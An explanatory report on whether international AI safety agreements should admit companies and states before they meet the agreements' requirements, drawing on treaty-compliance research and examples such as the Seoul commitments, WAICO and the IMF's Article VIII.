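# Admitting Members Before They Comply: Entry Rules for International AI Safety Commitments

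## What does it mean to admit members first and expect compliance later?

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or by acting in ways its operators cannot stop. Since 2023, governments and companies have signed several international agreements on AI safety. Political scientists call such a set of shared rules, together with any body that runs it, a regime. Every regime has an entry rule, which sets out who may join and what a candidate must do first.

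Suppose a regime requires its members to have a safety framework, a published document in which a company states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) asks to join without one. The existing members can turn the company away until it writes a framework, or they can admit it and give it a year to write one. The parties to a treaty face the same choice when a state applies to join before its parliament has passed the AI safety law the treaty requires.

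### Three entry rules

Under a meet-first rule, a candidate must satisfy the requirements before the regime admits it. In most countries, for example, lawyers must pass an exam before they may practise.

Under an admit-first rule, a regime admits candidates that do not yet meet its requirements and expects them to do so later. Accounting firms hire trainees on these terms. Trainees draw a salary from the first week but must pass the professional exams within a few years, and the firm can dismiss those who keep failing. If the firm dropped the exams, it would just be hiring unqualified people. Similarly, a regime that lets anyone in and asks nothing of them afterwards does not have an admit-first rule, because its members have no requirements to work towards. A member's progress from entry to meeting the requirements is called convergence.

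Staged admission grants membership rights in steps, as the candidate meets the requirement for each. Many places license young drivers this way, with a learner's permit, then a licence that forbids driving at night, then a full licence.

The boundaries are blurry in practice. A regime with a meet-first rule may grant transition periods, which excuse a new member from some requirements for a fixed time after entry. If it grants enough of them, it effectively has an admit-first rule.

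*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed something close to staged admission for a group of government bodies that test advanced AI models. Countries with an established AI safety institute would be core members, with votes and access to everything the group shares. Countries whose safety work was just beginning would be associates, who could join working groups and see some of the material but could not vote. Other governments, companies and universities could be observers. Adan, Guest and Araujo argued that admitting more countries would bring money, staff and legitimacy, but that newcomers might have less expertise or weaker cybersecurity, which matters when core members see all the shared material. They added that strict entry requirements could be wasteful if every country had to build an institute to join.

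These tiers are staged admission only if an associate that builds an institute moves up. Adan and colleagues also suggested associate status for countries that do serious safety work but that the core members are reluctant to work with closely, and they had China in mind. Such a country cannot earn promotion by meeting a requirement, because the core members' reluctance is holding it back.

"Admit first, converge later" describes a rule and is not the name of a school of thought. The closest named proposal today is "reverse enlargement", which would let countries such as Ukraine join the European Union before they finish the reforms that candidates normally complete first. The question for AI is when an admit-first rule would produce more safety than a meet-first rule or staged admission. Researchers have written little about this. Most of the evidence comes from older regimes, chiefly the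 EU, the World Trade Organization and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and applying their lessons to AI is reasoning by analogy.

### Signing, membership, compliance and effect

Signing a treaty declares support for it, but for most treaties a signature does not bind the state. The state must also ratify the treaty, meaning that it formally consents to it, usually after a vote in its parliament. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. According to Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, the EU signed that month and ratified in May 2026. Andorra, Canada, Israel and Japan had signed by June 2026 but had not ratified. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, so the register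 gave no date on which it became binding, even for the EU.

Membership means holding the rights and duties that the regime gives to insiders. A company joins a pledge as soon as it signs, because there is nothing to ratify, but a state can sign an agreement long before it joins. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that 29 countries became founding members by signing its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Others signed later, including Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam at a second signing described in the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had just become the first to ratify, as 曹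 and 孙 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. A country could therefore call itself a founding member before it had accepted any obligation.

A member complies when its conduct matches the rules, whether or not the rules caused that conduct. The effect of membership is the part of its conduct that would have been different had it stayed outside. The AI companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks. That autumn, Adan and colleagues knew of three that had done so: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All three had published a first version before the summit, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023 and Google DeepMind four days ahead of it. They complied, but signing can hardly have caused Anthropic and OpenAI to publish those first versions, though Google DeepMind may have timed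 its own with the summit in mind.

A member can also become safer without complying. A company with no safety testing might join, build half of the testing programme it promised and miss the deadline. This will be common in the early years of an admit-first rule, because the members the rule exists for all start out below the standard. A meet-first rule produces nearly full compliance on the first day because it admits only members that already meet the standard. The share of members that comply at a given date is therefore a poor way to compare the two rules.

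### Depth and breadth

Depth is how much a regime requires beyond what its members would do anyway. Breadth is how many members it has. A long, strict rule can be shallow if everyone it covers already behaves as it requires.

In one hypothetical agreement, five developers promise to let outside testers examine every model before release, which none of them would otherwise do, and four keep the promise. In another, thirty developers promise to publish a safety policy. Twenty-seven already have one, and the other three write theirs, so all thirty comply. The second agreement has six times as many members and full compliance, but it changes the conduct of only three companies, while the first changes the conduct of four. Counting companies also doesn't measure how much risk each agreement covers. Only a few companies build frontier models, and an agreement that includes all of them matters more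 than a larger one that includes none.

Depth also differs from member to member. A duty to have a safety framework requires little change from Anthropic, which has had one since 2023, and a lot from a developer that has never written one. A meet-first rule keeps that developer out until it writes one. If it does so in order to join, the rule has worked at no risk to the members, but if it stays out, the regime has lost the member it could have changed most. Much of the disagreement over entry rules is about which way candidates will respond.

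### What AI regimes ask of their members today

Members of international AI commitments can be states, companies or both, and most of their promises have no legal force. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) describes states' international commitments on AI as soft law and notes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important forums.

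Only companies sign the Seoul commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page was still adding signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, when frameworks were due. Companies also sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025 as a voluntary way to show that they meet their existing duties under the EU's AI Act. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is open to both countries and companies. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The group that Adan and colleagues wrote about consists of governments and has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began with ten members, including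 the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya.

| Instrument | Who may join | What must be done before joining | What is due afterwards, and by when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | AI companies | Sign | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | No outside body |
| EU code (2025) | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Sign | Measures on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety; grace period to August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office |
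| Paris Call (2026) | States and companies | Sign | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents; no deadline | Outside testers, "where appropriate" |
| International Network (2024) | Governments, through an AI safety institute or similar body | No formal eligibility procedure as of late 2024 | Joint work on testing, standards and information sharing | No formal procedure as of late 2024 |
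| WAICO (2026) | Any sovereign state | Sign and ratify the founding agreement | Cooperation on skills, technology and standards; no published deadline | Official summaries mention no checks |

None of the five requires candidates to prove that they already meet a safety standard, but most are not admit-first regimes because they lack a requirement with a deadline. Only the Seoul commitments and the EU code combine easy entry with a definite requirement afterwards, and only the EU code has an authority that can act when a member falls short. The AI Act complicates the comparison because it also binds companies that never sign the code.

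### Values-gated and open membership

Besides setting the obligations shown in the table, some regimes also restrict what kind of state can join. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen AI instruments and institutions and found two approaches to membership. A values-gated body admits states that already share certain political values. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, defines itself by human rights and shared democratic values. The Council of Europe's treaty has a similar basis, and its preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values (Council of Europe, *Convenția-cadru a Consiliului Europei privind inteligența artificială și drepturile omului*, Romanian translation). An open body requires only that a candidate be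 a sovereign state. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for openness: "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (quoted in Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

Guey and colleagues think values-gated bodies give up members to gain cohesion, while open bodies accept thinner shared norms to gain members. To test this, they scored each instrument's founding text for its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted its emphasis on rights and safety. The four values-gated bodies scored between −1.0 and −1.5, and the four open ones scored between 0 and +2.0, with WAICO the highest.

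In this sample, the bodies that were easiest to join gave safety and rights the least relative weight. The finding rests on fifteen cases that Guey and colleagues picked and scored by their own judgment, without testing whether other coders would agree, and they scored WAICO from its plans a month before it existed. The open bodies differ a good deal, since the United Nations and UNESCO pair their development work with human rights. Guey and colleagues also predicted, among other things, that WAICO would draw mainly developing countries and overlap little with the Global Partnership. The founding members fit the first prediction fairly well. There is some overlap with the Global Partnership, since TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Brazil and Serbia, which belong to both.

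A values gate restricts membership to politically acceptable governments, while a meet-first rule requires governments to meet safety requirements before they join. A regime can have either without the other. A democracy with no AI law can pass a values gate and then write its law as a member. A regime open to any government could still require inspectors to approve a country's laboratories before it joins. Arguments about which governments are politically acceptable therefore do little to settle whether safety requirements should come before or after entry.

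WAICO is open, but it does not yet have an admit-first rule for safety. CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), from China's state broadcaster, reports that joining will not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development, and that the priority is skills and access to technology. If that holds, members have no safety standard to converge on. That could change, since RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions. If those standards come to cover safety, members would be converging on rules written after they joined.

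## Why might joining make a member comply, and why might it remove the reason to?

A company that joins an admit-first regime without a safety framework can immediately attend meetings, see other members' test results and tell its customers that it has joined. Because it gets most of what it wanted before writing the framework, membership itself has to give it a reason to write one.

Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about why states keep promises that no world government can enforce. Chayes and Chayes (1993), whose followers make up the management school, held in *On Compliance* that most states mean to keep their promises, and that those that fall short usually need help, time or clearer rules. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), of the enforcement school, answered in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that demanding promises tempt states to cheat,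 and hold only if the penalty for cheating is large enough. Both schools wrote mostly about states already in a treaty, so applying their arguments to the moment of entry takes some inference, and applying them to AI companies takes more.

### Why members fall short

Chayes and Chayes assumed that states generally tend to comply with treaties. They admitted that neither this assumption nor its rival, that states comply only when it suits them, could be proved, but they thought theirs was more useful to people trying to improve compliance. They also found it plausible, because governments spend years negotiating treaties and need not sign the ones they dislike. Once a treaty is in force, officials tend to follow it as they follow other rules, because they have no time to keep redoing the cost-benefit analysis, and a colleague who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do.

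If this is right, deliberate violations should be rare, and Chayes and Chayes thought they were. They blamed most apparent violations on vague treaty language, a lack of money or expertise, and the time that large changes take. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had reported their use of these chemicals in full, as the treaty required. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help.

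A rule requiring compliance before entry would have kept those countries out for lacking something that other members could supply. Chayes and Chayes observed that treaty drafters often start with light obligations that nearly everyone can accept and tighten them later. The first ozone treaty, in 1985, required little more than cooperation on research and policy. The Montreal Protocol added a 50% cut in the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the members agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000 instead.

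This is not quite an admit-first rule, because the countries that signed in 1985 had no strict standard to fall short of. They agreed to one later, as members. Transition periods are a closer precedent. Chayes and Chayes found them in treaties as far back as the 1945 agreement on the International Monetary Fund.

### What membership can change

Existing members can pay for a newcomer's reforms or send people who know how to carry them out. Under the Montreal Protocol, richer members promised to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying, which Chayes and Chayes say no earlier treaty had done on a significant scale. Such help works when a member wants to comply but cannot, and does little when it could comply but would rather not. A government setting up its first AI testing body may well lack expertise, but a frontier developer that spends billions on computing can afford to write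 a safety framework, so if it has none, the reason is probably not a lack of means.

Members may also have to let inspectors in. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that the body that checks compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty carries out routine and special inspections. An admit-first regime needs inspections most in the early years, when newcomers are furthest below the standard, so their duty to allow inspections has to start on the day they join.

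It also needs rules that an inspector can check. Chayes and Chayes described how governments tried from 1954 to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea. The discharges were very hard to measure, and the results were poor. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which a port official can see, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Downs and colleagues added that ports could now detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Because the visible rule and the larger penalty were introduced together, the case cannot show which of them raised compliance more. For AI, the analogy suggests preferring a rule to keep a log of every safety test, which an inspector can read, to a rule to test with due care.

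Peer review depends on members having to explain themselves to one another. Chayes and Chayes thought this was the usual way to enforce treaties. The accused state offers an excuse, the others examine it, and in the end the state must either comply or openly break its word. In the 1980s the United States objected to a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty limiting missile defences allowed early-warning radars like this one only along the edge of a country's territory, and it stood some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove it.

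The Soviet Union had other reasons to give way, because the United States had made progress on future arms agreements depend on the radar. Japan also had more than one reason to accept a ban on ivory imports in 1989. The head of its environment agency said that Japan wanted to avoid isolation, but the United States had also hinted at trade sanctions, and the other members might have refused to hold their next conference in Kyoto. Reputation seems to work best on a member that still wants something from the others. It also needs a precise rule, because a company that has promised to test its models "where appropriate" can usually find an excuse not to.

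Officials who meet their foreign counterparts every few months may come to share their views and working habits, a process scholars call socialisation. Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, compared this with conditionality, which means making a benefit depend on a stated reform. Kelley studied laws on ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania during the 1990s. European organisations sometimes only argued for a law, through visits, letters and public reports, and sometimes made admission depend on it.

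Arguing alone rarely changed a law, and when it did, few politicians at home had opposed the change and the effect was moderate. Making membership conditional worked even against strong opposition, and became more necessary as opposition grew. Persuasion still mattered, because outside experts often shaped what the new laws contained once a government had decided to act. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, similarly argued that in countries in the region that had violated human rights and democratic norms, lasting compliance required the prospect of joining the EU or NATO.

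All four countries in Kelley's study already belonged to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), so the OSCE, much like an admit-first regime after entry, could not withhold membership. From 1993 it kept missions in Latvia and Estonia to work on citizenship and language, and it could advise and criticise. Its position is a reason to doubt that regular meetings will bring members into line.

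Kelley, however, measured laws rather than beliefs, which may change more slowly. Minority rights were also a hard test for persuasion, because politicians such as Slovakia's prime minister Vladimír Mečiar gained votes from nationalism. Few voters are likely to resent a rule about testing AI models, though the companies that pay for the tests may.

Membership can also help people inside a country or company who already want the reform, by giving them a promise to cite. Chayes and Chayes conceded that some states signed human rights treaties without seriously intending to keep them, but argued that the treaties helped set off the revolutions of the 1980s in Latin America and Eastern Europe. Safety staff at an AI company could similarly cite a signed commitment when a product team wanted to skip a test. This works only if the promise is public and specific and the people citing it are free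 to speak.

Opponents of compliance can organise too. *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, describes a model by the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin in which an international body decides whether to announce that a government is breaking the rules. The announcement alerts both the people who would gain from compliance and those who would lose from it, and the latter may spend more on defending the status quo.

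### How entry uses up leverage

Downs and colleagues agreed that states mostly comply with their treaties, but thought the management school had drawn the wrong lesson. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. Its orchestras make as few mistakes as those in a rival district that made no cuts, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may just have switched to easier music. States also choose their treaties, so a good compliance record may mean only that they promised little. This is one form of selection effect, which complicates any attempt to measure what membership does.

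In one model, two countries each charge 100% tariffs on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other cuts. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In the model's example, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

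The record seemed to Downs and colleagues to fit their argument. Most American arms control treaties since 1945 had required little, while trade rules and European integration had become more demanding as their enforcement grew stronger. They also cited research finding that the Montreal Protocol mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. If so, one of the management school's main examples is a shallow treaty. But judging a treaty's depth means guessing what states would have done without it, and Downs and colleagues called their own measure crude.

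If deeper promises need larger penalties, the timing of entry matters, because the largest penalty in many regimes is loss of membership. Existing members can deny entry to a candidate by doing nothing. Once they have admitted it, they must agree among themselves to suspend or expel it, which may mean a quarrel with an ally or a large customer. If it leaves, their inspectors may also lose access. Knowing this, a member that has missed its deadline may reasonably doubt that anyone will act. A regime that admits members before they comply therefore gives up much of its leverage over them at entry.

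Some regimes have admitted countries first and tried to shorten the wait for reform by setting a tight deadline. Kelley notes that the Council of Europe sometimes admitted countries on a promise to change a law by a set date, most often within six months.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the order of entry can matter. Membership is worth 10 a year to a candidate, in money or anything it values as much, and each year counts 0.9 as much as the year before. The total is 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, or 100. Meeting the regime's safety requirements costs 60, once.

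Under a meet-first rule the candidate pays 60 to get 100, so it complies and comes out 40 ahead.

Under an admit-first rule, the candidate becomes a member before it decides whether to comply. Suppose that, as before, complying costs the candidate 60 and the benefits of membership are worth 100 to it. If a member that defaults has a 50% chance of losing those benefits soon after entry, defaulting saves 60 and loses 50 on average, so the member defaults. A member complies only when the chance of losing its benefits, multiplied by their value, is greater than the cost of complying. Here the chance would have to be above 60%.

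A grant of 20 can change the result by lowering the cost to 40, which is less than 50, so the member complies. But the regime could have given the same grant before entry, as the EU does with its candidates. This candidate would not have needed it, because it complies without help under the meet-first rule. Aid by itself is therefore no reason to admit members first.

Admitting first helps when members can receive or be subjected to something that outsiders cannot. Suppose the benefits of membership are worth 100, only members accept inspectors, and inspections raise a defaulter's chance of losing those benefits from 50% to 70%. A defaulter then loses 70 on average, which is enough to make the member comply. But this only makes the admit-first rule as effective as the meet-first rule. To do better, it has to bring in candidates that would otherwise stay out.

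Suppose compliance costs a second candidate 110, while membership is worth only 100. Under a meet-first rule, it stays out. Under the weak admit-first rule, it joins because it can enter without complying first, then defaults and is a member in name only. A stronger threat would not make it comply, since even certain expulsion would take away no more than 100.

| Cost of complying | Entry rule | What the candidate does | What the regime gains | What the regime loses |
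|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Meet-first | Complies, then joins | A member that meets the standard | Only the time spent waiting |
| 60 | Admit-first, 50% chance of penalty | Joins and defaults | Access for inspectors, regular contact | The compliance it could have had by waiting |
| 60 | Admit-first, 50% chance of penalty, aid of 20 | Joins and complies | A member that meets the standard | The aid, which a meet-first rule would have saved |
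| 110 | Meet-first | Stays out | Keeps its benefits for members that comply | Any view of what the outsider is doing, and any influence over it |
| 110 | Admit-first, 50% chance of penalty | Joins in name only | Access for inspectors, regular contact | Benefits given for nothing, and the value of membership as a sign of safety |

Whether a regime should admit the member in the last row depends on how much the regime's inspectors can see and how much harm the member can do with what it learns by joining.

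It takes less aid to get a candidate to comply before entry than after it. A grant of 20 lowers the second candidate's cost of complying from 110 to 90. That is enough under the meet-first rule, where the candidate gets 100 for complying, but far too little under the weak admit-first rule, where it has only 50 at risk. The regime must offer a little over 10 to get it to comply before entry, and more than 60 after.

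The regime also has to know which candidate it is dealing with, because a grant of 20 to every applicant would be wasted on the first candidate. Thompson and Verdier describe the general problem in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*: offering every state the same agreement wastes incentives on those that could have complied for less, while tailoring terms to each state means negotiating many separate deals.

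The case for admitting members before they comply is strongest when only joining can lower the cost of complying. Suppose members share safety tests that they cannot show to outsiders, because the tests reveal how to make a weapon. With those tests and some help from other members' engineers, the second candidate's cost falls from 110 to 45. It now complies even under the weak admit-first rule, because 45 is less than 50. Under a meet-first rule, it never sees the tests and never joins. Existing members take a risk by sharing the tests with a newcomer that may still default, but they could reduce it by admitting the newcomer in stages and releasing the less dangerous tests first.

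### Delay and recurring costs

The example makes the meet-first rule look more effective than it is, partly because it assumes that membership follows as soon as the candidate has complied. Kelley pointed out that EU candidates faced political losses at once, while membership was distant and uncertain. If the first candidate has to give up 60 now and wait five years to be let in, membership is worth only 59 to it today, and it stays out.

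Letting it in on the first day does not solve this, because it would collect five years of benefits whether or not it reformed. A check at the end of the fifth year would put the same 59 at stake, even if expulsion were certain. If the regime instead expels any member that has not paid for its reforms after one year, the member has 90 at stake and pays. Staged admission works similarly for a candidate still outside, since it brings some benefits forward and ties them to early steps.

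The example also treats compliance as a one-time cost. That is roughly true of passing a law or building a laboratory, but a developer has to test every new AI model. Suppose the cost is 6 every year instead of 60 once. Under a meet-first rule, the candidate complies for the first year, gets in, and then faces the same choice as any other member. It can keep complying, at a total cost of about 60, or stop and take a 50% chance of losing benefits worth 100. It stops, because the expected loss of 50 is less than 60. When costs recur, a meet-first rule keeps out candidates that never start complying, but it cannot make members continue, so both kinds of regime depend on what they can do to members that stop.

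Followers of the management school would object to this approach because it holds fixed what they expect membership to change. They would argue that a member whose officials come to believe in safety testing will find it less burdensome than it seemed before joining. They may be right, but Kelley's results suggest that a regime should not count on this where domestic opposition is strong.

### What newcomers do to the rules

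Members usually have a say in later rules, and those that find the present rules hard to meet have a reason to want weaker ones. Even without votes, a regime that needs everyone's agreement may settle on what its least willing member will accept. Downs and colleagues suggested that regimes might limit membership to states that will seldom have to defect, so that those members can set deeper rules and enforce them. They asked whether regimes have to choose between depth and a wide membership, and answered, "We do not know."

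In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) noted that many international organisations start small and expand, and gave a rational-choice explanation for it. They claimed that organisations that start with few members tend to end up deeper than those that start with many.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) explains the argument for delaying admission with an example of eleven states that share a body of water and differ in how much they want to cut pollution. If a majority sets one limit for all members, it will be the one the middle member prefers. That is the sixth-keenest state if all eleven belong, but the third-keenest if only the keenest five do, so the smaller group sets a much stricter limit. The five founders therefore do better to set the rules among themselves and admit each of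 the other states only once it supports those rules.

Gilligan objected that this follows from requiring every member to accept the same limit, which many treaties don't do. The Montreal Protocol and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, let countries emit different amounts. In his model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to 3.47, and a treaty that also includes the fifth reduces it to 2.18.

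The fifth state's own cut accounts for only part of the difference. The other four emit a combined 1.47 when it stays out and 0.84 when it joins, because its cut makes the treaty more valuable to them, so they accept tighter limits. In this model, a broader treaty never has looser limits, except possibly the one the proposing state sets for itself, and it can have tighter ones.

This supports wide membership, but it supports admit-first rules somewhat less. In Gilligan's model, every member keeps its promise because the others would stop cooperating if it cheated. The fifth state meets its lighter duty, whereas a newcomer under an admit-first rule has the full duty and has not yet met it. To fit his argument, a regime would have to set obligations that start from the newcomer's lower level and rise on specified dates, and respond when the newcomer misses a date.

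The model also assumes that the treaty fails for the time being if any invited state refuses, so no invited state can stay out and still benefit from the others' cuts, though the fifth state would prefer to. And because pollution adds up, one state's laxity matters less if another cuts more, which may not hold for AI accidents.

Gilligan accepted that the trade-off between breadth and depth is real where members must share a single policy. The EU, for example, has one external tariff, and its members debated whether a "hard core" should adopt a single currency while others waited. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect the trade-off in a large group's first agreement but not in follow-up agreements, because the states' preferences differ most at the start. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a ‚Depth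 versus Participation‘ Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, think the dilemma is too simple, because depth has several dimensions and a treaty can be demanding on one and lenient on another.

Even a shallow agreement may be worth having. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a shared good that builds up over time, such as progress against climate change, where many small contributions help. In the model, countries do better under broad, shallow agreements that do not last than under narrow, deep ones that do.

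Cooperation can also become shallower without anyone voting to change the rules. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, distinguishes what members have agreed on paper from how much they cooperate in practice. An admit-first regime starts with a gap between the two. If early members see newcomers keep their benefits while missing deadlines, they may stop trying to comply as well. Chayes and Chayes, however, thought most states keep complying when a few do not, up to some tipping point.

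An AI regime could keep newcomers from weakening its rules by letting them vote only after they meet the standard, much as Adan and colleagues proposed for associate members of the network of AI safety institutes. It could also follow Gilligan and let some duties differ between members. A developer whose models are far from dangerous could reasonably run fewer tests than one whose models might help someone build a weapon. Rules for guarding shared secrets are more like a single currency. A thief needs to get into only one member's computers, so a lower security standard for newcomers reduces everyone's protection. Members that fall short on security would not receive the secrets until they meet the standard.

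## How can we tell whether joining changed anyone's behaviour?

A difference in behaviour between members and outsiders does not by itself show that joining changed anything. Candidates choose whether to join and regimes choose whom to admit, so the two groups usually differ before anyone signs.

### Why members and outsiders are hard to compare

Suppose 40 AI developers are invited to join an agreement on letting outside testers examine their models, and 20 accept. A year later, 16 of the 20 members use outside testers, compared with 8 of the 20 non-members, so the agreement seems to have doubled the rate. That estimate changes once we count how many companies in each group used outside testers a year before the agreement.

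| | Using outside testers a year before | Using outside testers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 members | 14 | 16 | +2 |
| 20 outsiders | 6 | 8 | +2 |

The members were already eight companies ahead before the agreement, and each group then gained two, perhaps because large customers had started asking for test results. In these invented figures, the agreement changed nothing. The members' earlier lead reflects the selection effect that made Downs and colleagues distrust good compliance records.

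Selection can also make an agreement look worse than it is. Suppose twenty companies join, most of them with poor reputations, and the number using outside testers rises from 4 before the agreement to 10 after, while the number among outsiders stays at 14. The members still trail the outsiders, even though only the members improved. The political scientist Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. Only the sick take it, so we learn little about the drug by comparing the two groups' health afterwards.

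Requiring members to comply before they join tends to make membership look more effective than it is, while admitting them before they comply tends to make it look less effective than it is.

### Ways to correct the comparison

The last column of the table shows the simplest correction, called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the outsiders' change from the members' change (here, 2 minus 2). It gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agreement. A company that joined because its new chief executive cared about safety, for example, would probably have improved faster than the outsiders even without the agreement.

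The comparison's starting date also matters. If some members hired testers two years before entry so that they could get in, a comparison that starts one year before entry would wrongly count that hiring as something they would have done anyway.

One method, matching, compares each member with an outsider that resembled it before entry, for example in size, wealth and past conduct. This accounts for measured differences but can't account for unmeasured ones, such as how determined a government is to reform.

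A third method models the decision to join alongside the conduct that follows:

- tendency to join = measured causes + *u*
- tendency to comply = effect of membership + measured causes + *e*

The terms *u* and *e* stand for everything the researcher could not measure. If states with a high *u* also tend to have a high *e*, some hidden cause is making them join and comply. The model estimates how closely *u* and *e* move together and removes the hidden cause's share from the estimated effect of membership.

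Because nobody observes *u* or *e*, the model alone is not enough to estimate the effect of joining. Researchers can assume that *u* and *e* follow a particular statistical distribution, though this assumption may be wrong. They can also look for an instrument, meaning something that makes joining more likely but affects conduct in no other way. If the organisers of an agreement chose whom to invite by lottery, the lottery would be an ideal instrument, but real instruments meet these conditions less well.

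### The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII

Political scientists have tried these methods on Article VIII of the treaty that established the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions. For example, its government must let an importer obtain the currency to pay a supplier abroad.

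A country can join the IMF without accepting Article VIII, under a "transitional" arrangement that has no deadline. The Fund therefore admits members first and hopes they will take on the article's obligations later. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, estimated that a new member had about a 25% chance of accepting Article VIII within five years and a 50% chance within 31 years.

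Accepting the article is closer to meeting a requirement before entry, because the Fund usually presses a country to lift its restrictions before urging it to accept. Acceptance is permanent. The Fund gives no reward for it and seldom punishes a breach. The Dominican Republic accepted before 1967 but restricted payments every year from 1967 until 1997. Simmons thought governments accepted to reassure investors, who would think worse of them if they broke their word.

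The raw difference is large. In von Stein's count, which used Simmons's data, countries that had accepted the obligation restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76% (1,326 of 1,746) for countries that had not.

Simmons studied 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 and controlled for measured causes such as trade shocks, economic growth and borrowing from the Fund. One year after a country's last restrictions, the estimated probability that it would impose them again was 87% without acceptance and 69% with it. The gap peaked at 27 percentage points in the second year and had almost vanished by the sixth.

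Von Stein looked at what countries did before they accepted Article VIII. The share of eventual signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. By then their conduct was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries already bound. She used a model of the decision to sign to estimate the article's own effect, which was 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and close to zero after that. She concluded that Article VIII worked mainly as a screen, because the effort of qualifying kept out governments that would not have complied.

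Governments might instead have reformed early so that they would have a good reputation once they signed. Von Stein doubted this because some reintroduced restrictions a couple of years after signing, when breaking their promise should have hurt them most. Future signatories had also restricted less than countries that never signed, even decades before signing.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that intends to comply when it signs may be tempted to stop during a later crisis. They also argued that reforms made in anticipation of signing are an effect of the treaty, which would make the total effect larger than Simmons had first reported.

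Their statistical objection was that von Stein's model included a variable that predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes such estimates unreliable. They also switched off her correction for selection, leaving the rest of the model alone, and the effect for countries one year past their last restrictions rose only from 13 points to 16. Most of the gap between her result and Simmons's therefore came from other choices, chiefly how each had accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions.

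Simmons and Hopkins then tried matching the 66 countries that accepted the article during the period with close counterparts, drawn from 1,634 six-year stretches of other countries' histories. Each counterpart had restricted payments as often as the country it was matched with over the four years before signing, and was similar on economic and political measures. These included openness to foreign capital and membership of the trade agreement that became the WTO, which they used as signs of political will. They found counterparts for 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.

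Acceptance cut the probability of restrictions by an estimated 17.7 percentage points in the year of signing and 24.2 points in the year after. These estimates were imprecise, and the range for the second ran from 3.9 to 43.1 points. Simmons and Hopkins conceded that matching cannot rule out unmeasured causes.

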